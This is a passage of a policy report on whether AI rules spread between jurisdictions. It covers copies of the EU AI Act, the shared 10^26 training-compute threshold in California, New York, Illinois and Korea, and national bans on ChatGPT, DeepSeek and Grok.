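Outside Korea, governments that borrowed from the Act borrowed its high-risk class, in which duties depend on a system's use. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in the sample had adopted the Act's category of general-purpose AI models by name. They must mean the legal category rather than the phrase, since "general-purpose AI" is the defined term in eight of the 52 definitions they collected, including some of the EU's own. Governments defined "generative AI" in 27 definitions and tended to define it by the kind of content it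 produces. They did not adopt the EU's approach of creating a separate class of models with its own duties for whoever builds them.

One likely reason is that governments can reach users more easily than developers. Kenya can fine a Kenyan bank that relies on a faulty credit model, but it has much less power over the Californian company that trained the model. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the mapping existed before they took on a role in AI, and they mostly place duties on organisations they already supervised. The drawback is that a country that checks only how its own banks and hospitals use a model has to rely on someone else to find faults in the model itself.

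The mapping is biased in the EU's favour because Schwab and colleagues based their four subjects and their definition of general-purpose AI partly on the Act. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the whole world.

### Korea, Brazil, Canada, Peru and Kenya

The table compares five countries whose laws or bills resemble the Act, using information from Schwab and colleagues and CEPA.

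| Country | Law or bill | Compared with the EU Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Duties for risky uses and very capable models, but no bans, small fines and no compulsory outside audit | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk, with binding duties on providers | Approved by the Senate in late 2024, in committee at the end of July 2026 |
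| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | A similar framework based on risk | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Peru | Two AI laws | Follow the EU's blueprint, with weak oversight and no definition of general-purpose AI | Enacted |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 | Would make providers assess risks and would create an AI commissioner | In committee at the end of July 2026 |

Korea has gone furthest. Apart from the EU, it is the only jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample that has, on its own initiative, legislated binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. But its law is much lighter than the EU's. A developer of a "high-impact" system files a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU can fine a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue for the worst offences.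 The government also paired the law with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies.

It is unclear whether Korea requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 of the Korean law among the binding evaluation provisions that apply to developers, but they also conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on them.

Brazil's bill is closer to the EU text, although Bologa reports that pressure from industry has weakened some of its high-risk provisions. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect the country to move to a general AI law, because the government's priority is getting AI into commercial use. Peru had seventeen more AI bills pending when Bologa wrote, but analysts doubted it had the oversight to enforce even the laws it had passed.

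Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a 2023 Kenyan bill to set up a society for robotics and AI and to license the technology. Kenya's 2026 bill, which places duties on providers, looks more like the EU's approach, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Kenya got the idea from Europe. Okolo and Raji also report a common criticism that EU rules copied by poorer countries may not fit those countries' societies, economies or capacity to enforce them. The African Union's AI strategy uses different risk categories from the EU's, including one for environmental harm, such as electronic waste and possible threats to water supplies from data centres, and one for risks to African values.

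The clearest evidence of direct copying comes from Chile. A Chilean expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said the government had modelled its substitute text closely on the AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and the experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

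Chile's bill suggests why the Act has influenced more drafts than laws. A ministry can easily copy a foreign text, but the text then has to get through hearings and votes, where people outside the ministry can ask whether it fits the country. An agency that accepts a foreign approval of a single product may not face that kind of check.

### Do companies follow the Act outside Europe?

Companies can apply the Act outside the EU whatever their governments do. The Thomson Reuters Foundation gathered data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of those that cited the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU.

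Few companies in the dataset cited the Act. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, cited it. About 96 of these, or roughly 3% of the dataset, were outside the EU. The Foundation says the effect is not yet broad and is concentrated where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to align with EU rules.

Hajdari says the foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many may have one, because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people in the EU use. US companies made up 35% of the foreign group, and many of the North American ones do substantial business in Europe. A Texan company that cites the Act because it sells hiring software in France is obeying a law that applies to it. This would be evidence of a Brussels effect only if the company gave job applicants in Texas the same protection, and we can't tell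 that from a line in a disclosure.

Citing the Act is also easier than changing how a company works. In the dataset, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the reviews.

Privacy policies give a more direct comparison with the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI providers in five countries, up to August 2025. Five providers, including DeepSeek in China, named a "data controller", a term the GDPR defines. Only Mistral, a French company, cited the AI Act, and it published extra terms to explain who is responsible for what under the new law.

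This comparison favours the GDPR, because privacy policies naturally mention privacy law and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only that August. The shared wording is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Tao and colleagues found that providers reuse one another's clauses. DeepSeek could have taken a GDPR term from a competitor's policy without thinking about the EU.

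The GDPR did not make companies treat everyone alike. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil.

### Can a company comply only in Europe?

Whether companies apply the AI Act worldwide depends heavily on Bradford's last condition, that they can't easily treat Europe differently. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over this condition. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split AI compliance by market more easily than they could with data protection. To meet the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store data, process it and record users' consent, and they then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. With AI, companies can use the same trained model in every country and change only the documents that go with it. They can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone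 else the minimum, at little extra cost.

Iradukunda (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be expensive, so Iradukunda expects the companies that sign the code to treat it as a minimum worldwide.

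Suppose that, because of the code, a company trains its model to refuse to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. A user in Nairobi gets the same refusals, because they are part of the model. But the company's report on how well the refusals work is a separate document, and the Kenyan government may never see it.

Christoph and Iradukunda therefore disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough. These are the models that the code's safety measures cover. Whatever companies learn to build into a model will tend to be present wherever the model is used, while paperwork and rules about how an employer uses a system can be limited to Europe. Some measures fall in between, such as a filter that screens users' requests, which a company could switch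 off in some countries and leave on in others.

Crum similarly argues that developers can adapt AI applications in cars or medical devices to particular countries, as they already do with many phone apps. Governments that buy AI for their own use can set their own terms.

When a safety measure reaches other countries because it is built into a model, people there depend on Europe's judgment about which dangers matter, even though their governments have copied nothing. If the code overlooks a danger, few other governments have a law that would make the developer look for it. The code also binds only the companies that sign it, and in 2026 the EU abolished the Commission's power to extend it to companies that haven't.

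### Copying the Act's weaknesses

A government that copies the Act may also copy its faults. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued this in 2024, before the Act took effect. In Crum's summary, they argue that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on the more limited methods of product safety law. If it became a global standard, other countries would adopt an approach that fails to meet its own aim and might even make those rights easier to undermine.

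The EU wrote the AI Act as a law about products because of its constitutional limits. It can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and it has broad powers over the single market but no general power to make laws on fundamental rights. Most national governments don't have this limit, so most countries that copy the Act adopt a compromise they didn't need to make.

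Product safety law works best when someone can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If hiring software ranks older applicants slightly lower, each rejection may look like a small harm that nobody can trace to the software, but someone who applies to fifty employers that use it may not find work at all. A provider that assesses its own product, as the AI Act often allows, could easily miss this. In the EU, privacy and discrimination laws might still protect the applicant, but a country that copied the Act without having similar laws would lack that protection.

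Almada and Radu warn about what would happen if the Act spread widely, which it has not done so far. Almada argues in a 2026 chapter that the Act is unlikely to become a global gold standard. The warning still applies to the individual countries that are drafting laws based on the Act.

### Copying or learning?

Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong way to understand the Act's influence, and prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, governments face a common problem and none of them knows which rules will work. Each tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and borrows whatever seems to suit its conditions. The EU is one participant among many and learns from the others too.

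Crum finds support for this in the Act. Apart from its bans, its register of systems and a few transparency rules, the Act mostly sets out procedures and leaves detailed standards for later. It also contains two quite different systems of supervision. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk uses, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models almost alone. Crum doubts that other countries will copy this whole arrangement, since the EU itself seems to be keeping its options open.

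The mapping by Schwab and colleagues supports part of this account, in that governments borrowed selectively and most kept their own approach. There is much less sign that they learned from one another's results. No one could have learned how the EU's high-risk rules work in practice, because those rules do not yet apply. Many governments seem simply to have extended the powers or guidance of existing regulators. In Korea, for example, the only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, and the reports go through the financial supervisor's existing system.

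Crum also expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for online platforms, which would make a single global standard less likely. The market for AI applications may be that fragmented, but only a few companies build frontier models.

### When the EU postponed its own rules

The EU has now delayed its high-risk rules, the part of the Act that other jurisdictions had already taken up. Most of those duties were due to begin in August 2026. On 27 July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, a category that no other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample adopted by name, began on schedule.

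A country with similar high-risk rules will have no European enforcement to learn from until at least the end of 2027. The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the details to European standards bodies, so a country that copied only the Act lacks them. Its companies may have to comply before their European competitors do. Foreign suppliers will also be less likely to have already done their EU paperwork, which was one of the practical advantages of having the same rules.

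When the EU amends the AI Act, laws copied from it don't change automatically. Each government has to notice the amendment, decide whether the reasons for it apply at home, and change its own law. That can take years, as it did when US agencies had to replace the phrase "inherently religious" in rules they had copied. A government that delays its own law only because the EU delayed the AI Act would be herding again.

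Few countries face this problem because few have finished copying the Act. Brazil, Chile and Kenya can still change their bills. Norway is adopting the Act through its treaty with the EU, so it can adopt the delay the same way. Korea's rules for high-impact systems took effect almost two years before the EU's will, but Korea's duties are lighter and its own ministry applies them. Peru may be more exposed because it has already enacted laws modelled on the EU's and has less capacity to work out the missing details itself.

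## Why do several AI laws use the same computing-power threshold?

Lawmakers have copied a single number more readily than they have copied the EU AI Act. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have all passed rules for AI models whose training takes about 10²⁶ operations or more. This number is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. It comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and his officials chose it to fit the models of that year.

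### Which models cross the line?

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. The number needed to train a language model is roughly:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

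Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of 10²⁶. The table compares this model with a smaller and a larger one.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
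| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in computing, and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. A developer can make this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use such thresholds despite their faults mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

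### Why 10²⁶?

Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model above the threshold, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. According to Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who attended a briefing, an official said the administration wanted a threshold that no existing model reached but that the next generation probably would (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had been trained with an estimated fifth of that computing power. Training runs were doubling in size every six months, and at that pace developers would get from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 14 months.

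The figure was therefore a forecast of how big the next models would be, not an estimate of how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scharre said that experts did not know how to define dangerous models. The order required the commerce secretary to write a definition and update it regularly, and used 10²⁶ in the meantime.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Under the AI Act, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, unless its provider shows otherwise. Heim and Koessler infer that the EU wanted to cover models at the frontier, while the United States wanted to cover only those beyond it. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, fell between the two thresholds. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* describes the EU as following Biden in measuring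 computation, which would mean that it copied the measure but set a different threshold.

### How the number spread

California's legislature was the first to use the 10²⁶ threshold after Biden's order. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers assess their largest models for critical harms and would have banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the computing threshold was the same as the one in Biden's order.

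The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, also gave a reason much like the administration's, writing that 10²⁶ was "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that lacked dangerous abilities, based on the evidence at the time. That was a good reason to leave out the models of 2024, but it did not show that later models trained with the same amount of computing power would be safe.

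Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". An expert group he then set up warned in June 2025 against relying on any single threshold. It pointed to the EU, which can also consider factors such as a model's test results and number of users. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the vetoed bill.

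SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert group's report, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Of these, only SB 1047 had used 10²⁶ as its threshold. When the committee discussed which models the bill should cover, it did not estimate how much computation makes a model dangerous. But SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. They mostly have to publish information about their models and risk assessments and report serious incidents, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

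New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the act's main definition required both 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had the same two figures, which suggests, but does not prove, that New York took them from there. After the governor signed the act, lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended act dropped the cost condition but kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

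In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model almost exactly as California's SB 53 does. The enacted law also closely follows the other two states' thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers modelled the bill on the other states' laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to help create a "de facto" national standard.

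In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT attributed its choice of a 10²⁶ threshold to "overseas regulatory trends" and advances in the technology. A footnote lists the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. The document includes no calculation to explain why the ministry preferred the higher figure.

The South Korean ministry said that it had focused on promoting AI rather than regulating it, and the higher threshold suits Korean companies. On the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean developer had trained a model above 10²⁶ by the end of July 2026, so for now the threshold affects only foreign developers. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had decided to keep the decree largely as drafted.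 The ministry also added conditions. According to the US International Trade Administration, a model above the threshold has the extra safety duties only if it also meets criteria such as using state-of-the-art technology and potentially having a broad impact on fundamental rights.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Korea published its draft almost ten months later.

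The evidence of copying is stronger here than for most laws that resemble the AI Act, because Korea named its sources and the states reused California's wording. It is less clear whether this was herding, because the followers seem to have had no estimate of their own to set aside, and some had other reasons for their choice, such as giving industry a common standard. The California committee's analysis, the translated Korean announcement and ABC News all mistakenly describe the threshold as operations per second, which would make it a speed instead of a total. They could easily have made this mistake independently.

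### How the number can be wrong for everyone

The threshold was originally set at 10²⁶ because that was just beyond the largest models in October 2023, but that reason no longer applies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power used in training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold kept just beyond the largest models would have risen to about 6 × 10²⁷ by October 2026.

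A lawmaker who worries about dangerous abilities might want the threshold to fall instead, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed every year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023, an equally capable model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It would fall below the threshold in all four jurisdictions that use 10²⁶, but such models would stay above the EU's threshold for a few more months.

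Distillation can get a model under the threshold faster. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less computation. New York's RAISE Act, as signed, addressed this by also covering models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York lost that clause when it adopted California's definition, which doesn't include one.

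Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used twice as much computation for this as for the main run, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts later training too, so the model would cross California's threshold. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, partly because developers would otherwise have to report again for every modified version. That method would leave the model well below the threshold.

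None of these totals include the computation a model uses to answer questions. A developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it run for longer on each problem. LawAI, a research institute, lists this as one reason that models below a threshold may eventually need regulation.

Some dangerous models may not need much computation. Biden's order had a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and one model had reached it by mid-2024, according to Heim and Koessler. California and Illinois left out this threshold because their laws cover only models "designed for generality of output". Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense, because there is little evidence on how the abilities of biological models grow with computation.

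A shared threshold also gives developers a single limit to stay under. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations avoids the duties in all four jurisdictions, but not those in the EU. Regulators may find this hard to check, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves.

### Why share a number?

A common threshold makes compliance easier, whether or not 10²⁶ is the right number. A developer that operates in all three states has only one definition to learn and one total to calculate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

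Supporters also argue that the number does not have to be very accurate, because it is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to pick out models for a closer look, then test what each model can do to determine most of the precautions its developer must take. Other laws work similarly, such as the EU's requirement that online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users there. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, called computing power "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, replied that there was "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk.

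The filter argument works better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous ones below it. Testing can show that a model above the line is harmless, and in the EU its provider can then ask to be exempted from the extra duties. But a dangerous model below the line may never be tested. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. California's legislators acknowledged the problem without solving it, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

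### Who can change it?

A wrong threshold does less harm if someone can correct it quickly. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. Biden's order gave the commerce secretary the job of updating its threshold, and SB 1047 would have given that job to a state board. Korea put its threshold in a decree, which the government can change without a new act of parliament.

In California and Illinois, officials can only recommend that the legislature change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. The state's technology department will advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the first report is not due until 2029. LawAI had warned California's expert group that lawmakers would probably leave out ways to update the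 law unless someone pushed for them.

The states have therefore made a temporary federal number more permanent. At the federal level, President Trump's June 2026 order sets up only a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, with a 30-day window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

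## Do bans on AI products spread from one country to others?

Bans on AI products have spread less readily than the 10²⁶ threshold. Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Other European privacy authorities asked questions and opened investigations, but none seems to have followed with its own ban, judging by *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), which traces regulators' responses to that company. But when Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026, Malaysia and the Philippines did the same within a week.

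| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Italy, March 2023 (first in the West) | Italy, 30 January 2025 (first in the West) | Indonesia, 10 January 2026 (first in the world) |
| Legal basis | EU privacy law (GDPR) | EU privacy law (GDPR) | Indonesian rules for online services |
| Stated reason | Unclear use of personal data, inaccurate answers, weak age checks | Inadequate answers about personal data, some of it stored in China | Sexual deepfakes of women and children |
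| What others did | Scrutiny by other European authorities | Investigations across Europe, bans on government devices in many countries | Blocks in Malaysia and the Philippines, an investigation in the UK |
| Outcome | Access back within weeks | Italian ban still in force a year later | Blocks lifted between 21 January and early February |

### Why quick succession proves little

Southeast Asia's three blocks of Grok in six days may have been separate reactions to a common shock rather than copying. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January 2026, people were using a new Grok feature on a mass scale to undress women and children in photographs. Suppose three regulators each decide independently to block Grok, and each is equally likely to act on any of the 14 days from 3 to 16 January. The chance that their first and last decisions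 come no more than five days apart, as these did, is about 34%. Even if copying always produced a cluster that tight, seeing one would only about triple the odds that the regulators had copied.

The date each regulator began its own inquiry is more informative. A regulator that opened its case before the leader acted was responding to something else, at least at first. If it also collected evidence that the leader didn't have, it could have reached a different decision.

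The legal ground for a ban is weak evidence of whether one regulator copied another. A regulator has to cite its own country's law even if it got the idea abroad, so it may have copied a ban that was based on a different law. Within the EU, authorities share one privacy law, so they may cite the same law without copying each other. A regulator that mentions the one that acted first may not have copied it either, because it may have already made its decision and not want to appear to act alone. A regulator that did copy may prefer not to say so.

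The way a ban ends can be better evidence of whether one authority is copying another than the way it begins. If a follower lifts its ban when the leader does, it may be relying on the leader's judgment, or the developer may have fixed the problem everywhere at once. If the follower lifts its ban at a different time, after its own checks, it was making its own judgment by then.

### Did Malaysia and the Philippines copy Indonesia?

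Malaysia started its case against Grok a week before Indonesia blocked the tool. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that the Malaysian communications regulator sent notices to xAI and X, Musk's social network, on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mostly pointing to its system for users to report images. The regulator decided that this did not address the risks in Grok's design, and ordered a block on 11 January. Its notices cited a section of Malaysia's 1998 communications law. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) reports that Indonesia used a 2020 regulation requiring online services to keep prohibited content off their systems.

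Indonesia's block may have made Malaysia's decision quicker or easier, but the Malaysian regulator would probably have acted soon anyway. *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (The Vibes, 2026), a report on the Malaysian minister's statement to Parliament, says that similar action in Indonesia and the Philippines reflected "international best practices". But that was on 22 January, eleven days after Malaysia's block, and the Philippines acted later than Malaysia, so its ban could not have influenced the decision.

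The Philippines' ban is a more likely case of copying. When the country blocked Grok, its technology ministry said it was "closely monitoring global actions against Grok AI", according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). Two neighbouring countries had already blocked the chatbot, and it is unclear whether the ministry had begun its own case before then. But the ministry cited the Philippines' own cybercrime law, and officials were sceptical of X's promise to restrict the tool. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," the acting head of the country's cybercrime centre told AFP, as The Peninsula reported.

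In the cascade model, followers copy a leader because they can't see its evidence. With Grok, everyone could see the images, so no government needed Indonesia's assessment to know they were harmful. The Philippine government could still have learned from its neighbours that a block was practical, or that it would not be alone in confronting X.

The three blocks ended separately. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after a joint technical assessment by several agencies (Darang, 2026, *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*). Malaysia followed on 23 January. On 27 January, Indonesia, which had acted first, was still waiting for X to confirm that it had complied (Bernama, 2026, *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance*), and it began restoring access only on 1 February. If the Philippines and Malaysia had been relying on Indonesia's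 judgment, they would have had good reason to wait until it lifted its block.

Other governments saw the same images and did not block Grok. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January, two days after Indonesia acted. Ofcom can't order a block itself and can ask a court for one only in the most serious cases. In Southeast Asia, the three governments had already blocked or restricted platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal goods. Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* argues that this experience let them move quickly. It also argues that religion is a poor explanation, because other religious or conservative societies faced similar harms and did not act as aggressively. The article is a commentary and doesn't compare countries systematically, but differences in existing powers would explain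 why these three acted so fast and the UK didn't.

### Why did no other privacy authority follow Italy?

Copying was easier in Europe, where national privacy authorities enforce the same GDPR and could all read Italy's reasons. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so no single authority was in charge of the case and each could act alone. The authorities could also have followed Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT. Christakis and Raj mention no second ban on it, although they cover that episode only briefly. In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover other AI services.

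Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek its first questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that people who had already registered could still use the app. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

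Ireland's authority had written to DeepSeek on 29 January, the day before the Italian order, and a Belgian consumer group filed a complaint the same day. Over the next two weeks, authorities in France, Greece, the Netherlands, Croatia, Poland and Germany asked questions or began investigations, while Luxembourg and Lithuania warned the public. Italy's order may have prompted some of these inquiries, but an authority that opens an investigation because Italy did can still reach a different conclusion.

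Berlin's privacy commissioner came closest to a second ban. In June 2025 the commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek from their German app stores, but neither company removed it. Berlin relied mainly on the GDPR's rules for transferring data abroad, while Italy's Garante, on this point, relied on the rules for keeping data secure. Christakis and Raj think that Berlin may have misread the law, because European guidance says that a foreign company collecting data directly from users is not making a "transfer" in the GDPR's sense. If so, any authority that copied Berlin's reasoning would have repeated the mistake.

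South Korea's privacy regulator did its own investigation of DeepSeek and found more specific evidence than Italy's regulator had, but chose a milder measure. It found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a company called Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without telling them or getting their consent, and that the app had no way to keep children out, although DeepSeek's terms barred users under 14. On the regulator's recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

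### Bans on government devices

Many more governments stopped their own staff from using DeepSeek. The US Navy did so on 24 January 2025, four days before the Garante sent its first questions, so it cannot have been following Italy. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January, according to McConnon and Nicoud's *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*. Christakis and Raj give 27 January, which would put the release after the Navy's order. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek on one of its networks on 28 January, and NASA banned it on 31 January. Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries acted in February, as did Texas, New York, Virginia and Oregon. The Czech government acted in July.

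These device bans required less evidence than Italy's order. The Garante had to find that DeepSeek had probably broken the law before ordering it to stop, but a government can keep a product off its own computers just because it doesn't trust the product. A mistaken device ban also does little harm, since staff can usually use another chatbot. Governments may therefore have less reason to examine the product themselves.

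Some governments were applying rules they already had. The Dutch government, for example, cited its policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), which reprints a Reuters list. Arkansas banned DeepSeek together with two Chinese social media apps. Belgium's own cybersecurity centre had done an assessment. Virginia's governor cited security research that found code in the DeepSeek app capable of sending login details to state-owned China Mobile.

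DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". South Korea's intelligence service said on 9 February that the app collected typing patterns, and three days later Oregon cited the same practice in its order. DeepSeek later told the Korean privacy regulator that it had written that line before deciding what data to collect, and that it had never collected keystroke data. If that is true, the intelligence service and Oregon made a correlated error. Their other reasons would still hold, including the storage of users' data in China, which DeepSeek openly stated.

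It is hard to tell how many of the device bans resulted from herding. Most of the governments had similar worries about China before DeepSeek became popular, and would probably have been wary of it on their own. But governments that acted later could have seen more of the other bans. Tennessee and Arkansas, for example, both acted on 6 March, and Kansas passed a law in April. The number of departments covered is also a poor measure of how many officials judged the matter. Canada's chief information officer made one recommendation to all federal departments, and the agency that runs computer systems for 43 of them put it into effect at once.

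Some of the clearest signs of following come from companies that copied their governments. Three Australian telecoms firms, Optus, TPG Telecom and Telstra, banned DeepSeek from work devices after the Australian government did. Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did the same after the Japanese government restricted its ministries' use of DeepSeek. Companies have less access to intelligence than their governments, so it may be sensible for them to defer on a question of espionage, but their bans are not independent evidence that DeepSeek was dangerous.

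### What did the developers change?

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy within weeks by doing much of what the Garante wanted. It improved its privacy notices and let people keep their data out of training. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier practices, and OpenAI appealed.

DeepSeek made more changes for South Korea than for Italy. Before its app returned to Korean stores on 28 April 2025, the company added an age check, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their prompts out of training. It also stopped sending new prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. In Europe, DeepSeek added a section on EU law to its privacy policy in February. It appointed an EU representative in late May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to. But in January 2026 its European policy still offered no clear way to keep prompts out of training.

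Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because the regulator had a record of tough enforcement and South Korea may have been a more valuable market than any one European country. They also point out that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees when regulators in a dozen countries began writing to it. A European authority that left the case to the Korean regulator would have gained little for its own citizens, because DeepSeek made several of these changes for one country only.

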